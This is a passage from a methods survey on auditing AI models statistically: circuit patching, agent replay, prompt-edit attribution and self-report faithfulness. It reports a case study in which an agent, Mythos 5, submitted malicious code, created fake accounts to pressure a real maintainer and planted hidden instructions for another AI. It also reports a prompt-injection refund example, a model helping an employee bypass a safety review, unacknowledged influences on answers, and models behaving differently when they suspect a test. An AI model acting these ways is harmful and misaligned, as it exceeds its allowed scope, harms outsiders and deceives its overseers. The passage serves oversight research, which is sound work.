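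Asiaee tested this on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals were about 0.005 wide. To establish that the 13-head circuit's average recovery was at least 0.90, betting needed 102 prompts and the simpler version needed 1,875. Across Asiaee's experiments, betting reduced the number of prompts needed by a factor of about 10 to 30. But recovery in these circuits averaged 0.96 to 0.97, and scores so close to the maximum can't vary much. The reduction would be smaller for a component whose effect varies greatly between prompts.

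An auditor may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to reveal failures. Asiaee allows this by giving less weight to results from interventions that the auditor tried more often than the stated distribution requires. This keeps the estimand the same, but it did not make the search faster in the experiments. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a compressed image classifier had low fidelity, and sampling based on earlier failures needed 118. Showing that another compressed classifier had high fidelity took a median of 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively.

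### Testing thousands of components

If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had any effect, an auditor who tested each at the 5% level would find about 1,600 significant ones. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. An estimate must then be about 4.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of about 2, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about six times as many prompts.

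Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported, so an auditor who uses a rate of 5% and reports 200 edges should expect at most about 10 to be false. This suits a preliminary search, while Bonferroni is better if even one false finding would be a serious problem. Asiaee uses Bonferroni for scans of many components and recommends, as the next step, false discovery methods that remain valid when results are monitored continuously.

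In both cases, testing whether an effect is exactly zero is often unhelpful, because many components have some tiny effect. An auditor can instead test whether each effect exceeds the smallest size that would matter.

Selecting the components with the largest estimated effects also exaggerates those effects. Suppose 100 components all have a true effect of 0.20, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest estimate will average about 0.45. The auditor should therefore re-estimate the selected components' effects on prompts that were not used to select them.

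### What transfers from regression

The bootstrap works almost the same way for a neural network as for a regression, with prompts or pairs of prompts in place of rows. It can take less computation because the network's weights stay fixed, so an auditor who has saved each component's score on each prompt can resample the scores without running the model again. If many prompts come from one template, the auditor should resample templates, because near-copies of a prompt provide little independent evidence. An auditor with a single transcript has nothing to resample without running the agent again.

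Comparing two components on the same prompts also transfers directly, as do correcting for multiple tests and checking results on new data. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, two compressed classifiers differed by 0.033 on the same tests. The simpler confidence sequence extended 0.067 on each side, which was too wide to establish a difference. The betting version extended 0.016 on each side, so it could establish that the classifiers differed.

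Some problems of regression inference are less serious for patching. Maleki, Sen and colleagues note in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) that good estimates do not guarantee valid measures of uncertainty when a dataset has very many variables. Exact patching measures each component in a separate experiment, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate thousands of coefficients jointly from a few hundred prompts.

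### What an interval cannot repair

A narrow interval doesn't show that the estimand is the right one. Asiaee compressed a digit classifier by removing half the neurons in one layer and tested it by swapping activations between images. The compressed classifier agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 69% when the chance was 50%. More tests would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which swap probability is relevant to an audit. Asiaee describes the method as a solution to estimation, not to the question of whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

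More data may also fail to distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. The two Greater-Than circuits that shared only three edges had 10 and 28 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively. Méloux and colleagues measured instability, which they distinguish from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since sampling noise and approximation error also make circuits change.

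A stable circuit may not be the only explanation of a behaviour. Suppose two heads do the same job and the search always keeps the one in the earlier layer. Every resample will then give the same circuit, with an overlap of 1, and the second head will never appear. The auditor can look for such alternatives by excluding the first head and searching again.

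## Explaining one safety-relevant output

An auditor with one transcript of an agent deleting a protected file can rerun the agent from the same prompt. If it deletes the file in 60 of 100 reruns, the auditor can estimate how often such deletions happen. But an incident report has to explain the original deletion, and the rate only partly explains it.

### One act and the rate of such acts

A factor caused a particular act, in the ordinary "but for" sense, if the act would not have happened without it. A factor raises the rate of an act if the act is more common with the factor than without it. Neither implies the other. Suppose that in 20% of runs an agent deletes a file only because of an instruction to work quickly, and that in another 20% it keeps the file only because of that instruction. The two effects cancel, so the instruction does not change the deletion rate, even though it caused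 the deletions in the first 20% of runs.

Rates can still put limits on the probability that a factor was necessary for a given deletion. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 60% of runs when the factor is in the prompt and in 12% when it is not. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so imagine taking 100 runs with the factor, about 60 of which end in a deletion, and repeating them without the factor but with the same random draws. About 12 of the repeated runs would end in a deletion, so at most about 12 of the 60 original deletions would still have happened. At least 48 of the 60 needed the factor, so the probability that it was necessary for a given deletion is at least 48/60, or 80%.

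In general, if the harm rate is $p_1$ with the factor and a lower $p_0$ without it,

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\;\le\;P(\text{factor was necessary}\mid\text{harm})\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

For a weak factor, these limits are too wide to be much use. If such a factor raises the deletion rate from 50% to 60%, the probability that it was necessary for a given deletion is between 17% and 83%.

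Reusing the random draws could narrow the range. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) found that a model on a local computer repeats a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. But models on shared servers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. And once an edit changes the text, the same draws apply to different words, so matching one run to another is partly arbitrary.

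### An audit with two prompt factors

The numbers in this example audit are invented. The prompt in the incident contained an instruction to finish the job without asking for help (factor A) and a warning that the disk was nearly full (factor B). The auditor runs the agent 100 times with each combination of the two factors, present or absent.

| Prompt | Runs in which the agent deletes the file |
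|---|---|
| Neither factor | 2% |
| A only | 10% |
| B only | 12% |
| Both | 60% |

These four rates answer several different questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far would the rate fall if we removed A from the incident prompt? | 48 points |
| How far would it fall if we removed B? | 50 points |
| How much does A add to a prompt that has neither factor? | 8 points |
| How much more do A and B add together than the sum of what each adds alone? | 40 points |
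| How can we split the 58-point rise into two shares? | 28 for A and 30 for B (Shapley) |
| How likely is it that a given deletion needed A? | At least 80% |
| How likely is it that a given deletion needed B? | At least 83% |

An engineer who can make only one edit needs the removal effects. These add up to 98 points, more than the whole rate, because each includes the full interaction of 40 points. The Shapley shares give each factor half of the interaction. A's share of 28 points is the average effect of adding A to prompts, half of which contain B. No single edit to the incident prompt changes the rate by that amount.

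The interaction has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval from about 27 to 53, so it is clearly real on the probability scale. In log-odds it is only about 0.7. If the two effects added up in log-odds, the rate with both factors would be 43% rather than 60%. The standard error in log-odds is 0.87, so these data can't show whether there is any interaction on that scale. Most of that uncertainty comes from the prompt with neither factor, where only two runs ended in a deletion, so more runs of that prompt would reduce it most.

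The data are also too noisy to rank the factors. Removing B saves 2 points more than removing A, but the standard error of this difference is 4.4 points. The Shapley shares differ by the same 2 points, with the same standard error.

The answer changes again if the auditor asks about all of the agent's work. Suppose A appears in 1% of prompts and B in half of them, independently. Removing A from every prompt would lower the overall rate of deletions by 0.3 percentage points, and removing B would lower it by 5.2. B is therefore a much larger cause of deletions in general, although the two factors were almost equally important to the incident. To explain the incident, the auditor needs to rerun that prompt with something changed, but explaining the overall rate requires prompts that represent how people use the agent.

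### Replaying an agent's decisions

An agent's run also contains many decisions, and the auditor may want to know which of them led to the harm. Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, treats a run as a series of states, actions and tool results that ends in a score between 0 and 1. The auditor changes one item and reruns the agent from that point many times. The auditor can redraw an action, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model.

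In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier. Asking another language model to read the transcript and name the responsible step works badly; the best accuracy on a benchmark Shah cites was about 14%.

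Redrawing one step at a time is complicated because the agent also remakes all its later decisions. Suppose the decision to refund goes wrong 30% of the time and no other step affects the outcome.

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Fall from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Deciding | 30% | 70 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |

The lookup gets the same score as the decision only because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, here the decision, and calls it the point of commitment.

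The rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If redrawing the last step produced a faulty call 2% of the time, 20 reruns would usually miss it, but 2,000 would detect it and move the point of commitment to the last step. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this shift. The point of commitment is also the last step at which the run can be rescued, which may come long after the agent formed its plan, so it is a good place for a monitor but doesn't reliably show where the plan came from.

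For steps that interact, Shah estimates Shapley values. The value of a set of steps is the probability of harm when the agent repeats its original actions at those steps and redraws the rest. In one test, Shah planted a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, so the probability of failure is 0.09 with both redrawn, 0.3 with one redrawn and 1 with neither. The exact Shapley value of each step is

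$$\tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)\big]=0.455 .$$

The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. Redrawing one step at a time would have given effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total of 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would have selected only the second step, though getting the first one right would also have prevented the failure.

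But as with the AND and OR gates, the Shapley values don't reveal whether the failure needed both steps or only one.

The planted tests show that the software calculates these quantities correctly when the system has a few separate steps and a known rule for failure. These tests are weak evidence about real agents, whose failures may have no responsible step. The demonstrations use imitation tools, so a rerun has no side effects. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay above methods that rely on signs of progress or trace where information came from. They also warn that text history alone may not be enough to restore the situation if the system has hidden state, the agent took irreversible actions or an outside service has since changed.

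Redrawing a step also can't detect a cause that makes the decision certain. If the customer's message produced a refund every time, redrawing the decision would always give a refund, and the auditor would have to edit the message to see its effect.

### Editing the prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) automates such edits with a method called CHIVE. The method samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and one model looks through them for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. A separate model judges how well the results support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

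Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. That result could also have meant that any renaming helps, so the other names tested matter. Names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. In a case closer to safety, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and the investigation traced this to a system prompt instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

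Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured outcomes as reliable but not the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. They also remove cases where an edit changed several things at once, or where the behaviour shifted for no apparent reason after small wording changes. This makes the test of explanations fair, but an auditor can't discard an incident just because the behaviour is unstable.

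Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. A model predicting whether an edit would change the behaviour did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. They did not test activation patching, because they allowed only tools that read activations without changing them.

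Thirty responses are enough to detect a fall from 87% to 3%, but not to study rare harms. If an edited prompt produces no harm in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Testing one edit at a time can also miss a cause that has a substitute, just as ablating one head can show little effect when a backup head takes over.

### Attribution within a reasoning trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. AttriCoT, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimates how much each part of one such text contributed to each later part. It removes one unit, such as a sentence, and leaves everything else as it was. It then measures the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of each later unit, and fits

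$$\text{log-probability of unit }t=\gamma_t+\sum_{u<t}\beta_{u,t}\,I_u ,$$

where $I_u$ is 1 if unit $u$ is present and 0 if not. The coefficients $\beta_{u,t}$ are the attributions. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units, since one run gives the log-probabilities of all the later ones.

With one removal per unit and no penalty on large coefficients, the equation fits the data exactly, and each coefficient is the leave-one-out effect. Two sentences that make the same point can therefore both get an attribution of zero. A second version of AttriCoT also removes randomly chosen pairs, as many as there are units. In a text with 50 units, it would test 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so it would have about a 4% chance of testing the pair that makes the same point. Even if it did, the equation has no interaction terms.

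Wei and colleagues tested the method with four open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, its attributions predicted the effects of removing text better than those of an earlier method that masks sentences, by up to 15% to 30% depending on the model. None of the tests involved harmful actions.

AttriCoT comes closest to explaining a single output because it concerns the exact words the model wrote. This is also a drawback for an audit, because removing a sentence might make "I will delete the file now" less probable and "Deleting the file" more probable. The attribution would then be large even though the agent's action was the same. AttriCoT also keeps the later text unchanged, so it measures only a sentence's direct influence, while Causal Agent Replay includes indirect influence too.

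### What models report about their own reasons

Asking the model why it acted would take much less work than any of these experiments. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how reliable the answers are. They asked models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and required the models to end each response by naming any information they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of four attempts when it was absent.

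Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 in balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and on non-influential suggestions. Guessing would score 0.50. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also said it was influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its acknowledgments were weak evidence of influence. GPT-5.5 did better, acknowledging 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

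Training a model to mention the influence in its reasoning didn't fix its final answer. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in the answer the user sees. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, trains the final statement directly on the results of removing the information. It raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86.

The labels in this study are leave-one-out effects estimated from few samples. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, then with four attempts the suggestion will be labelled influential in 31% of cases, non-influential in another 31%, and left unscored in the rest. Two suggestions of the same answer could also each count as non-influential. Zhou and colleagues avoided that case because their prompts with several pieces of information used conflicting answers.

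Im, Oldfield and colleagues also found unacknowledged influence in moral judgments (*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, 2026). Telling a model that the author of a story was in the wrong lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and Gemma's from 76.2% to 72.6%. A search of 500 responses from each model found that 113 of DeepSeek's and 4 of Gemma's openly acknowledged the suggestion. When the researchers kept a response fixed and changed only the prompt, they traced much of the influence to the model's activations at the question and at spaces and punctuation marks, which a reader of the text would not suspect.

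### The July 2026 incident

A real incident shows how much these methods can explain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

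AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in all 122 runs, so that access explains none of the difference between the 10 runs and the other 112. But no agent could have reached a real person without it, so it was a cause in all 10. AISI accepts that its design choices played some part in the incident.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the investigators edited this summary. They wrote 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the account was out of scope and that an attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, selecting the clarifications at random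 for each replay. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns, and another model simulated the tools' responses. The investigators counted a replay as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to or prepared to.

With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. The investigators then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, and attacks fell to 3 in 25.

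The original summary had called the real people "personas", which might have misled the model. The investigators replaced such words in every replay and the attacks continued, so the misleading labels were not necessary to keep them going at that stage.

Besides the instruction, the new section repeated that the accounts were real and told the model to undo its earlier actions, so any of the three could have contributed to the effect. The investigators added the section only to summaries that already had all 16 clarifications and did not report its effect without them. We therefore can't tell whether the instruction would have worked alone or whether the clarifications made it convincing.

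All the replays also began after the model had opened an account and posted a message with hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. The edited summary still listed the malicious code among the next steps. The experiment therefore tests what could have stopped the attack, not what started it. An auditor could investigate how it started by replaying from earlier points, as in Causal Agent Replay, or by removing the plan from the summary.

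The model's own explanations would have been a poor substitute. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the person was simulated, though many human programmers have such files. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as an attack went on. Another model reviewed the tool results in 25 of these replays. It judged that they pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and towards a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they say the evidence for that cause is indirect.

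To study how often models behave this way, they built 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four models. This is good evidence that the incident was not a fluke, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the scenarios differ from the incident in many ways.

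### Edits that look like a test

An edit can change whether the model thinks someone is testing it, which can also change its behaviour. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm, while one that suspects a test of its alignment may behave well for that reason alone. These beliefs shift the measured rate in opposite directions.

An invented example shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose the model suspects an alignment test in 10% of runs and never does harm in those, but does harm in two thirds of the others, so the overall harm rate is 60%. An auditor then adds a sentence saying the target is a real person. If the sentence has no direct effect but raises the share of suspicious runs to 70%, the harm rate falls to 20%. The auditor would credit the sentence with a 40-point reduction, although it might have no effect in real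 use if the model did not suspect a test.

Comparing only the runs without suspicion would give the right answer in this example, but the method isn't reliable in general. In the runs that remain free of suspicion after the edit, the model may be less careful in other ways. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but identified the purpose in 45% when someone asked afterwards. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

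The problem affects the comparison between models most. The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 attacked far less but suspected an alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better alignment from that of greater awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident replays because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Awareness is less of a worry for Mythos 5, since it kept attacking regardless of the clarifications.

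An auditor can partly control for suspicion by testing a comparison edit that is as long and emphatic as the original but irrelevant to the harm. If the comparison edit lowers the rate as much as the original does, the original's content was probably not responsible. The auditor can also separately vary the hints that the scenario is a test and see whether the original edit's effect depends on them.

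### One change at a time or every combination

In the two-factor audit, an auditor who removed only one factor at a time would need three prompts instead of four. With 400 runs in total, this would reduce the standard error for the effect of removing A from 5.9 points to 5.1. The auditor would still learn that the factors interact, because the removal effects of 48 and 50 points add up to more than the whole rate of 60%.

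Removing one factor at a time works here because most of the harm required both factors. If either factor alone had been enough, as in an OR gate, single removals would have suggested that neither mattered. An auditor should therefore always include a run with every suspected factor removed, even if testing all the combinations is impractical.

A factorial design tests every combination, which soon becomes impossible, and the 16 clarifications have 65,536 combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues tested random selections instead. This works well for measuring how much evidence it takes to stop an attack, but less well for finding which clarification matters. Some replays had many clarifications and others few, so the presence of one predicts the presence of another. If every selection of a given size was equally likely, any two clarifications had a correlation of 0.38, and a regression used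 to rank them would face the problem of correlated predictors. Including each clarification independently with probability one half would remove the correlation. The correlation doesn't matter for Mythos 5, because its attack rate never fell, so there was no reduction to divide among the clarifications.

A better use of a factorial design is to test a few broad factors. For this incident, they could be the clarifications as a group, the instruction not to attack, the plan in the summary and a hint that the run is a test. Four factors have 16 combinations, so 25 runs of each would take 400 runs, compared with the 225 replays that the investigators ran on each model before adding the instruction. The average effect of each factor would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and each interaction between two factors at most 10. Running only half of the combinations would save effort,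 but the auditor could not then distinguish some pairs of interactions.

Some combinations may also be contradictory, such as a summary that forbids the attack but still lists it as the next step. The model may then respond to the contradiction or take it as a sign that it is being tested. In one of the three replays where Mythos 5 attacked despite the instruction, it discussed the summary's conflicting statements in its reasoning. The investigators checked that their clarifications were compatible with one another, and a factorial audit would need a similar check, even if that meant leaving out some combinations.

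### Reporting rates without dividing credit

Järviniemi and colleagues reported how often the model attacked under each condition, without dividing responsibility for the attack among its causes. This is usually the better choice for one incident with a few suspected causes. In the two-factor audit, readers can use the four attack rates (2%, 10%, 12% and 60%) to calculate either removal effect, the interaction and the Shapley shares. They couldn't recover any of the rates from the shares alone (28 and 30), or tell whether one edit would have been enough. Another auditor can also repeat the measurement behind each rate.

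People who have to assign blame, for example between the company that wrote A into the prompt and the one whose software produced B, may still want shares. The Shapley value is a defensible convention, since it treats the two alike and its shares add up to the total. But the equal split of the interaction comes from the rule, not the experiment. Contracts or the law might instead place responsibility on, for instance, whoever could have prevented the harm most easily.

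Rates become harder to use as the number of suspected causes grows, because the table can run to thousands of rows. An auditor with 500 sentences to check needs a single score for each one to decide where to look, and AttriCoT or sampled Shapley values can provide it. The auditor can then remove the few highest-scoring sentences, separately and together, and give the resulting rates in the incident report.
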